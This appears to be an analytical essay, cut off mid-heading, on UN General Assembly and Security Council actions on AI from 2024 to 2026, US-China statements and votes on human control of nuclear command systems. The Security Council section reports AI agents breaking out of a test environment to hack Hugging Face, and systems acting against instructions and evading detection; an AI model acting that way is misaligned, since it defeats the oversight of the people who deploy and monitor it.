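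When the American delegation introduced the draft, it used stronger language than anything in the text, which had taken talks with more than 120 countries to produce. Its representative noted the "many existential challenges" of AI, in the UN press service's paraphrase, and said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". Her one example of harm in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* was AI-generated content that misleads voters, so "existential" may not have meant a threat to human survival.

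Munoz Tellez (2024) argued in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* that the Assembly had recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently". She was writing for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. She distinguished narrow AI tools from systems that might have agency and be able to take control, and called the risks of such systems "difficult to even conceive".

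The UN General Assembly adopted China's draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It is about helping poorer countries build and use AI, and it again excludes military uses. One sentence copies the American text's clause on improper or malicious design word for word, but replaces the American list of harms with the statement that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges", which hedges the claim twice. The only report the Assembly requested was on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

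The missing list of harms is poor evidence that China saw less danger in AI than the United States did. A resolution on training and infrastructure has little need for such a list, and China had already called for controllable AI in its October 2023 initiative. Neither resolution is much evidence of what any government thought about catastrophic risk, because a government could support both in full without having considered the subject.

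### What each power gained from the other's text

The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions. With China's support for resolution 78/265, Washington could present "safe, secure and trustworthy" as the global standard for AI, and the Chinese resolution later used the same phrase. With American support, China could present itself as the advocate of developing countries. Razdan, reporting for the South China Morning Post, called China's July resolution a "diplomatic win for Beijing" and noted its request for an open and non-discriminatory business environment.

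Most of that request came from the American text. In March the Assembly had recognised a need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In July it adopted China's text, which called on the international community to provide one. The United States could hardly reject the phrase, since it had sponsored it in March.

Co-sponsoring the call for non-discrimination committed the United States to little. Both resolutions refer to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse, and the Chinese one adds respect for intellectual property. On 21 June, ten days before the United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, its Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. Fortune (2024) reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked the rule on the day the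 resolution passed, but also said he was "very appreciative" of the American role and described the two resolutions as complementary. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution largely symbolic, the latest round in a "tug of war" between the two countries.

A government that thought AI was harmless would have had the same reasons to co-sponsor both texts. It would have gained goodwill from developing countries, language to quote later, and a favor owed by a rival. In the earlier calculation's terms, the likelihood ratio of these co-sponsorships is therefore very close to 1.

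### A consensus that did not last

The third resolution, adopted on 26 August 2025, created two bodies that cannot bind governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as an annual meeting of up to two days, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, at which the panel presents its report.

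The AI resolution was adopted by consensus, with no state asking for a vote. The EU's speaker said that the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world" about the UN's relevance. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to mistake this for giving up its priorities. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the text passed by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The American delegation was therefore willing to stand alone, and could have opposed the AI resolution in the same way but chose not to.

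Less than six months later, the United States did object. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, it asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel as constituted and called it and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to leave alone the technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition" in this century.

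So the United States either disliked the panel in August and kept quiet, or changed its mind over the winter, and the published record doesn't show which. Either way, anyone who counted the United States among the panel's supporters because the resolution passed by consensus would have been wrong by February.

The objection was to the UN's role in AI, and the other speeches were not about danger either. Britain wanted the panel to publish its working methods. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. Ukraine said it supported the panel but had abstained because it suspected that the expert Russia nominated had a conflict of interest. Although the Assembly was appointing scientists to assess the risks of AI, no delegation in the UN's summary of the meeting gave a view on how large those risks were.

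### What the powers told the Security Council

France held the Security Council's monthly presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting for 23 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's new scientific panel published an account of the attack just as the General Assembly's session opened.

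People outside government gave the plainest descriptions of loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The governments differed both in how they described the danger and in whom they wanted to deal with it.

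| Government | On the danger | On who should act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | National governments and companies; no global regulator |
| China | Risks in the technology itself and in its effects; misuse by terrorists | Stronger regulation, with the UN as the main channel |
| Russia | Human control comes first in reducing risk | Each state decides its own controls; talks between governments, by consensus |
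| France | Capabilities must not outrun people's ability to control them | Common rules within the UN |
| Britain | Governments must prepare for AI accidents | Governments, because companies cannot be left to protect the public |

The Russian position, as Xinhua summarised it in Chinese, separates the two questions most clearly. Russia's delegate spoke of human control much as the French foreign minister did but, like the Americans, wanted each state to decide for itself what control requires.

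The United States and China disagreed at the UN Security Council about who should govern AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Washington would accept no international system for controlling the technology and that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. China's Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported.

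Their disagreement about danger is harder to measure. Kratsios's remarks about governance don't imply that he thinks AI is safe. A government could be very afraid of AI and still trust its own agencies more than the UN, and he told the Council that American officials were working with AI companies to test new models. But a day earlier, in his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the Security Council in 2025, and concludes that the administration's dislike of global rules also reflects scepticism about risks on that scale. These sceptical remarks are better evidence of what the administration believes than its rejection of a global regulator, because an administration that merely disliked the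 UN had no need to make them.

China did not express much alarm either. In Xinhua's Chinese summary of Fu's speech, he asked for better regulation and emergency response for the risks "inherent" in AI and those "derived" from it. An inherent risk could be a system that escapes control, but he did not say so in the summary. Much of the speech was about trade: each country's right to choose its own AI products, the harm done by exclusive technology blocs, and the say of developing countries. Two months later he again told the Council that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology and warned against "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

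An observer could have predicted most of both speeches from the two countries' places in the AI industry alone, whatever either country thinks of the hazard. The leader in a technology has the most to lose from international limits. Its closest rival wants open markets, and a forum where developing countries have a majority suits it.

France is the more interesting case because its position changed. In February 2025 it drafted a summit text that dropped every reference to catastrophe, and the president's own envoy had dismissed such risks as science fiction. Nineteen months later, under the same president, it used one of its few chances to set the Council's agenda on the risks of frontier AI. Neither a new election nor a rival host's draft explains the change, which came after the Hugging Face attack had made the danger concrete. France may also have wanted to lead on a subject that Washington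 had abandoned, so the change could be strategic, but it is still better evidence of what France believes than another signature would have been.

### The November vote

Russia then brought its own draft to the Assembly's Second Committee, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to 72news.ru, the draft's title refers to supporting the work of the scientific panel and the global dialogue, which the Assembly had created by consensus the year before. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and CNews, a Russian technology site, report that the draft's 13 points affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies, and call for wider access for developing countries.

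The Second Committee approved the resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes's account of a 25 November UN press release, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but they rely on Russian state agencies and diplomats and so amount to one source, which makes the UN's figure safer to use. The full Assembly's vote in December is decisive, but the two results are usually similar because all 193 member states also sit on the committee.

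Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, Nakanune.ru reported. The reasons that delegations gave were about procedure, money and markets:

| Delegation | Vote or position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | Objected | It broke an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy |
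| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | In favour | But states should respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue |

None of these reasons depends on how dangerous AI is. The states that voted "no" also had different opinions of the UN's work. In February, Canada, Norway and Switzerland joined an EU statement welcoming the scientific panel, which the United States had opposed since the start of the year. In November, all four voted against a draft that, according to its title, supported the panel. Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat in charge of the draft, said Western states had used pretexts to delay important decisions. A simpler explanation is that they didn't want Russia to write the next text about bodies they had helped set up.

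The United States also objects to texts in this committee very often, so its opposition to one on AI shows very little about what it believes about AI risk. On the same day, it voted against a text on trade, which passed 134–3–47, and refused to support one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. A day earlier it had opposed several of the 12 drafts on development and tax that the committee approved, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). In November 2025 the committee had to vote even on a consumer product safety text, which passed 171–2–1, and only Argentina and the United States voted against another draft (UN General Assembly, 2025).

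The other 56 votes against the AI draft are less routine. The sandstorm and trade drafts each drew three votes against, while the AI draft split the membership roughly between Western countries and the rest.

### What political scientists can learn from the votes

Researchers have long used Assembly votes to estimate what governments want. A crude method is to count how often two states vote alike, but that count also depends on which topics come to a vote. Suppose two states always agree about trade and always disagree about sanctions. In a year with one vote on each, they agree half the time. If the next year has three votes on sanctions and one on trade, they agree a quarter of the time and seem to have drifted apart, although neither has changed its position.

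Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten designed a method to deal with this problem in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). They assume that each state has a position on a single line in each year, its *ideal point*, and that each resolution has its own characteristics, which they estimate at the same time. In simplified form, a state's inclination to vote no is

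*inclination = weight × position + chance*

Each resolution has a weight, which is large if the text sharply divides states at the two ends of the line and close to zero if it doesn't. A state votes yes if its inclination is below a lower threshold, no if it is above a higher one, and abstains in between.

This example uses three invented states and an invented resolution that creates a UN regulator for AI. Arden, at +1, is close to the United States on most questions. Corva, at –1, is far from it, and Brill is in the middle. The resolution has a weight of 2 and thresholds at –0.5 and +0.5, and the chance element follows the standard bell curve.

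| State | Position | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | +1 | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| Brill | 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Corva | –1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The researcher knows only the votes and estimates the positions and weights that make those votes most probable. If the resolution had a weight of 0.1 instead of 2, Arden would vote no 34 per cent of the time and Corva 27 per cent, so a "no" would hardly distinguish them. To compare years, Bailey and his colleagues use resolutions that return in much the same words session after session. They hold the characteristics of each such resolution constant, so a state that changes its vote has probably changed its position.

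This method cannot use resolutions adopted by consensus, because they have no recorded votes. Even if the researcher entered one as a yes from all 193 members, the best estimate of its weight would be zero, because it would not distinguish any state from another. Most Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, including all three on civilian AI from 2024 and 2025. The method uses votes in the full Assembly, so the committee vote of November 2026 would not count by itself either.

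Estimating each resolution's weight corrects for a year with many votes on one subject, but it doesn't correct for how the agenda is chosen. Sponsors decide which questions reach a vote, and a delegation that requests recorded votes on everything, even a list of scientists, creates data that would not otherwise exist. AI also lacks an old, often repeated resolution that could serve as a fixed reference for comparisons over time.

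Money also distorts the voting record. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that US aid buys votes, mainly through grants and direct support for government budgets. A state whose vote follows its aid appears to agree with the donor more than it does. Money can also affect votes without anyone buying them. Zambia abstained in November over funds for taking part in a meeting.

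Even with honest votes and a balanced agenda, the line would measure what Bailey and his colleagues interpret as a state's attitude to the US-led international order, not its beliefs about AI risk. Suppose the example had a fourth state, Dorne, at +1 beside Arden. Arden's officials think that AI could escape human control within ten years and want their own agencies to deal with it, while Dorne's officials think the idea is absurd. Both states have a 93 per cent chance of voting against the UN regulator, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. Arden could show its fears by voting for a warning about loss of control, but a warning mild enough for most members would probably pass by consensus, without a recorded vote.

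Votes are more useful as evidence when a state departs from its usual allies. Only Israel and one other state joined the United States in voting against the trade text in November 2026. Yet in February, on the day the United States voted against the scientific panel's members, Israel had associated itself with the EU statement welcoming the panel. Israel's general closeness to Washington would not have predicted that, so it is some evidence of Israel's view of the panel in particular. Its officials may have wanted an independent assessment of the risks, or influence over an assessment that might affect their technology industry.

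## Why did nuclear powers that affirm human control vote against a resolution demanding it?

The General Assembly leaves weapons out of its civilian AI resolutions and handles them in its First Committee, where recorded votes are routine. The committee approved 63 texts in autumn 2025, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. One of these texts was a new resolution demanding that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. None of the United States, Britain, France and China voted for it, although the first three had already made that promise in their own names and the United States and China had made a version of it together.

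### What Biden and Xi affirmed at Lima

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

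In its readout, the White House attributed criticism and concerns about Taiwan, trade and Russia's war in Ukraine to "President Biden", and the affirmation of human control to "the two leaders". China's foreign ministry devoted much of its readout to Xi's "red lines", such as Taiwan, but included the same affirmation in nearly the same words. The two governments therefore almost certainly negotiated that sentence, and it counts as an official position of both.

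The Western nuclear powers had already promised more than this. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the passage and points out that the working paper does not mention AI. Shanahan, a retired American general, also reports that the State Department put the same commitment into the first draft of its declaration on responsible military use of AI, but published a final version that did not mention nuclear weapons. He does not explain the deletion. Perhaps the department wanted to give other governments less to object to. Whatever the reason, the United States did not insist on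 the commitment in a text it hoped others would join.

In early May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three-power commitment. On 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the three-power wording about nuclear decisions. Reuters reported that China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

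China had therefore passed up at least two public opportunities to affirm human control before it did so at Lima. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was modest about the result, acknowledging that nobody had thought either side was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI.

### What "the decision to use" leaves out

Shanahan describes a nuclear launch as the end of a long process with many interdependent systems. The American air force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). American doctrine divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a leader has decided. At Lima, the two presidents affirmed human control over only one of these functions, deciding.

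The table compares the texts on a plain reading of their words.

| Stage | What AI might do | Lima, 2024 | Three-power text, 2022 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose targets and draw up options | Not covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered if done within NC3 |
| Warning | Judge whether sensors show an attack | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
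| Decision | Recommend a launch or start one | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Carrying out the order | Transmit and direct the strike | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

A government could therefore keep every word of the Lima affirmation while relying on a machine for most of the judgement behind a launch. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so less than 1 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. A president who has ten minutes and knows only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may believe that an alarm is almost certainly real. If she orders a launch, the affirmation is still satisfied, because a human made the decision.

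The same alarm is much more believable during a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, an alarm is genuine about 91 per cent of the time, provided that the system still gives false alarms as rarely as before. But armies move and jam one another's signals in a crisis, and an AI system's training may not have included such conditions. Shanahan worries most about this kind of distortion, and he expects it to get worse because people under stress tend to trust machines too much.

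None of the three texts clearly covers systems outside the formal nuclear network. Intelligence analysts may use a language model to summarise reports, and an image-recognition program built for conventional war may count missile launchers. Shanahan warns that output from such tools can reach a nuclear briefing without anyone there knowing that AI shaped it. The phrase "critical to informing" might cover these tools, but no government has said whether it does.

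In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, though he expected its indirect use to spread. He also quoted General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators that March that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep it subordinate to human authority. Both Cotton's plan and much of what frightens Shanahan are compatible with the Lima affirmation.

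### How much the Lima sentence reveals

The best reason to take the affirmation seriously is that China had been reluctant to make it. Two months earlier, at Seoul, it had declined a similar sentence, and it had also broken off its nuclear talks with Washington. It may have agreed at Lima because the wording was narrower. The Seoul sentence called for human involvement in the actions that inform a nuclear decision, which would involve warning systems that China keeps secret. At Lima, China affirmed human control of the decision alone. If the wording did make the difference, Chinese officials considered it carefully before agreeing, which makes the affirmation better evidence of what they believe than a signature given out of courtesy.

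The promise may also have slightly weakened deterrence. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has some reason to let its enemies believe that retaliation would be automatic. The Soviet Union built a system named Perimeter to send a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed its leaders. Publicly promising human control makes such a threat less credible. This matters more for China, with its smaller arsenal, than for the United States, though few people suspected China of having such a system.

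The timing can support either reading. Biden had about two months left in office, and Trump and Xi did not reach their own understanding until November 2026. China could expect little from Biden in return, so it probably did not agree to the sentence in exchange for a favour. But a promise to a departing president is easy to forget, and Xi may have meant it mainly as a friendly signal to Washington at an uncertain moment.

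Sullivan's admission is the first reason not to read much into the agreement. Downs and his colleagues would call it shallow, since neither government had to change anything it was doing. A leader who wants to be the only person able to order a launch also has a reason to reject automation, even if he thinks the software is perfect. Xi has spent years tightening his personal authority over the armed forces, and he could have affirmed human control to keep power over his generals, or over any machine they might build, without fearing AI at all.

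The affirmation also concerns only one of the four dangers set out earlier, the delegation of weapons decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders seriously worry about this danger. If 70 per cent of worried leaderships in their position would have agreed to the affirmation by November 2024, and 40 per cent of unworried ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.75 and the estimate rises to about 43 per cent. The observer's estimate of whether they fear that advanced AI will escape its developers should not change, because there is no reason to think that leaderships with that fear would have been more or less likely to agree than those without it.

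### What the resolution demanded

Mexico led the drafting of the resolution and began consultations on it in July 2025. The UN General Assembly record of the draft lists the main sponsors as Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects. The resolution does not mention that treaty, but the American and French delegations would have known that the sponsors belonged to it.

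The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution as 80/23 on 1 December 2025. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information that leaders receive and leave them less time to respond. It also lists technical weaknesses, including malfunction, intrusion by outsiders and "hallucinations" (confident false outputs). It warns that these could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The preamble describes a danger more exactly than anything in the Bletchley Declaration does, and it explains how the harm could happen.

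The operative part, where the Assembly asks for something, has four paragraphs:

1. It demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming this and putting it into practice, and to make sure that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums voluntarily, without prejudice to national security.
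3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

The second paragraph goes further than the affirmations had by asking governments to explain publicly how human control works in their most secret systems. The request is still soft, because reporting is voluntary and exempts national security. Mexico's delegate stressed that the text created no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic and unofficial record.

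The sponsors also tried to make it awkward for nuclear powers to oppose the resolution by praising commitments those powers had made. In the preamble, they quoted the Lima affirmation with approval and urged other states to make similar affirmations. In the next paragraph, they quoted the British and French commitment to human control and involvement.

None of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, and the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. According to the United Nations account, the opponents in the Assembly were the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The Central African Republic had not been among the eight opponents in committee. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026).

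UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Egypt voted yes but complained that the sponsors had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear powers that rejected it anyway. The host in the invented five-government negotiation gained every signature by weakening its text, but the sponsors here gained none of the votes they most wanted.

### The reasons the nuclear powers gave

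The record of the debate is much better evidence than the totals, since several governments explained themselves and some did not.

| State | Vote | Reason it gave | Affirmed human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Too little on the potential benefits of AI | Yes, in the same speech |
| Russia | Against | Too early; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states; key terms have no agreed meaning | No |
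| India | Abstained | Terms not agreed; AI might improve command systems | Yes, in the same speech |
| China | Abstained | None when it explained other nuclear votes on 30 October | Yes, at Lima |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None when it explained other nuclear votes on 30 October | Not in that speech |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None when they explained other nuclear votes on 30 October | Not in those speeches |

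France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western powers, has three sentences on the subject. The three powers object that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeat the 2022 commitment almost word for word.

The objection has some basis. The sponsors included a paragraph on opportunities, but it concerns AI that might help verify disarmament. It does not mention AI that might detect a missile sooner or filter out a false alarm, which are the benefits a nuclear power would care about.

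Even so, lack of balance does not fully explain why the three governments that cited it voted no, because others made the same complaint and voted differently. Australia wanted more on the opportunities and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the sponsors should have done more to explain how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

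The three may have voted against the resolution because they possess nuclear weapons and its demands would have fallen on them. They may also dislike any nuclear text that comes from supporters of the ban treaty. In the same speech, they rejected drafts that referred to that treaty and complained that other resolutions ignored the steps they had already taken towards disarmament. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in resolution 80/23, and a government that relies on nuclear deterrence will be reluctant to repeat it.

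Russia gave a fuller argument and did not restate any commitment. Its delegate thought it counterproductive to separate nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, the conditions under which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. He wanted to discuss these issues mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that governments had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment on the subject would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

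States on every side of the vote raised versions of this last objection, so it matters to anyone who relies on the Lima affirmation. India abstained partly because there was no common understanding of some concepts in the draft. Switzerland voted for the draft but regretted that it did not address what ensuring human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. Russia's delegate may have wanted only an excuse to vote no, but he was right that "human control" lacked an agreed definition. In September 2026, Russia told the Security Council that human control came first in reducing risk, and it could say so without contradicting its vote because the phrase still had no fixed meaning.

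India abstained rather than voting no. Its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but thought that AI might improve command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India's official position on delegating nuclear decisions to AI is therefore close to the American one.

China's silence is harder to interpret. It had affirmed human control a year earlier, and the resolution quoted the affirmation with approval. China's objections to a different nuclear text, from Japan, suggest a motive. On 30 October its delegate argued that the circumstances of nuclear powers differ too much for uniform standards of transparency, and that each should disclose information voluntarily. The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 requests transparency. China could easily have abstained because it supported the demand for human control but disliked the request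 to publish its doctrine, though this is an inference from a speech on another draft.

### Were the affirmations empty?

Disarmament campaigners read the vote as a warning. Bjertén and Varella (2025) write in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial on that year's committee, that it "signals grave danger" that nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposed the text or abstained. On this argument, governments that intend to keep people in control should have no trouble voting for the text.

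Nuclear powers routinely oppose nuclear resolutions, which weakens this reading. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the United States, Britain and France were all among the states that asked for votes on at least a dozen other disarmament drafts in the same session. Bjertén and Varella themselves report that the American delegation called for votes on texts the committee had long adopted by consensus and was alone in opposing a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests.

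The earlier arithmetic applies here too, again with invented figures. An observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a given nuclear power secretly plans to let a machine start a launch. If 80 per cent of governments with such a plan would vote against the resolution, and 60 per cent of those without one would too, a no vote raises the estimate only to between 6 and 7 per cent. The restatement of human control in the same speech should lower the estimate only a little, because a government with a secret plan would probably have said the same thing.

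The vote shows that these governments were willing to affirm human control in their own words, while keeping the right to decide what it meant. They refused when 118 other states proposed to word the commitment for them, extend it to every nuclear command system and ask for a public account. The burden of complying cannot alone explain why Britain and France refused, since the resolution asked for published policies only from states that had not yet acted, and both could have claimed that they had. They seem to have been protecting their right to define human control more than any particular use of AI.

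The joint speech before the vote is useful evidence about the American position. Biden's administration made the 2022 commitment. By October 2025 Donald Trump's government had abandoned many of Biden's AI policies and refused the Paris summit text, yet it joined Britain and France in repeating the commitment. It also did so in the wider form, which covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The resolution's sponsors had credited only Britain and France with that version, and had quoted the United States for the Lima sentence. Because the position survived the change of government, it probably belongs to the military and civilian officials who run the arsenal, and is weak evidence of what either president thought of AI.

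The supporters of the resolution also disagreed about how large the danger was. Egypt's delegate objected to the word "possible" in the title because he or she considered the risks real, and Zimbabwe's made the same point. Switzerland abstained in a separate vote on the paragraph about malfunctions and hallucinations because it thought the wording mixed ordinary computer failures with AI-specific problems and might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. All three voted for the resolution as a whole, but their views on the danger are further apart than those India and Japan expressed when they abstained.

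If the sponsors used the 2026 agenda item to hold a second vote on the same text, the result would show which governments had changed position. Bailey and his colleagues' method uses recurring resolutions in the same way. A move from abstention to support by China or India would be especially informative, because both could affirm the principle without voting for the resolution, and India did so again in October 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian research organisation ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

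### Military AI and autonomous weapons

On the day it adopted resolution 80/23, the Assembly also adopted two broader resolutions. The one on AI in the military domain passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The one on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against both, and Belarus also voted against the one on autonomous weapons. Britain and France did not vote against either resolution or abstain.

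The military AI resolution is the clearest case of a reversal. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States had voted for a similar one in 2024. Its explanation in 2025 was about who should govern the technology, not about the danger. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said Washington would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and called the attempt to settle AI's future there a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The resolution itself set up three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The delegation also claimed credit for American caution, pointing out that the US defence department had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

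Reaching Critical Will also lists the votes on single paragraphs, which show where opposition was concentrated. In committee, none of the preambular paragraphs of the military AI resolution that went to a separate vote drew more than two votes against, while the four paragraphs that drew three or four were all operative. The text on autonomous weapons followed a similar pattern in the full Assembly. Its two most opposed paragraphs, with five and four votes against, were both operative, though several others, including one operative paragraph, drew none. Delegations object mainly when the Assembly asks for action on a danger, and seldom when it only describes one. These votes are a biased sample, because paragraphs went to a separate vote only if an objector singled them out.

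Unlike the nuclear powers that voted against it, Iran supported resolution 80/23, which would have put demands on other states. Its delegate argued that nobody should ever delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. Iran then abstained on two texts that concern its own armed forces, one on military AI and one on autonomous weapons. China and Türkiye, a large exporter of military drones, also abstained on autonomous weapons. In most of these cases, a government's vote is easier to predict from whose conduct the text would affect than from what the government has said about the risk. Britain and France fit this pattern less well, since both have advanced armed forces and objected to neither text.

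Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action that the United States and China endorsed. The second produced the Seoul blueprint, which the United States endorsed but China did not. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, a list of 20 principles. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

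In New York, the American delegation ended its statement by welcoming engagement on military AI "outside the UN". Three months later, the United States refused to endorse the declaration at the A Coruña summit, although the summit was outside the UN and the declaration was not binding. So the UN's role cannot have been the only objection, and Washington was avoiding statements of principle about military AI in general. Britain and France endorsed the principles at A Coruña two months after voting against the nuclear resolution. They were willing to accept general rules for the use of AI in war, in a forum they had helped to shape, but would not let the Assembly write rules for their nuclear forces.

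## What do the US–China statements of 2026 add, when each side words them differently?

In 2026 the United States would not endorse other governments' principles on military AI, but it negotiated with China about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each government gave its own account of the results, and American officials made further claims in speeches and interviews.

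### From Beijing to Shenzhen

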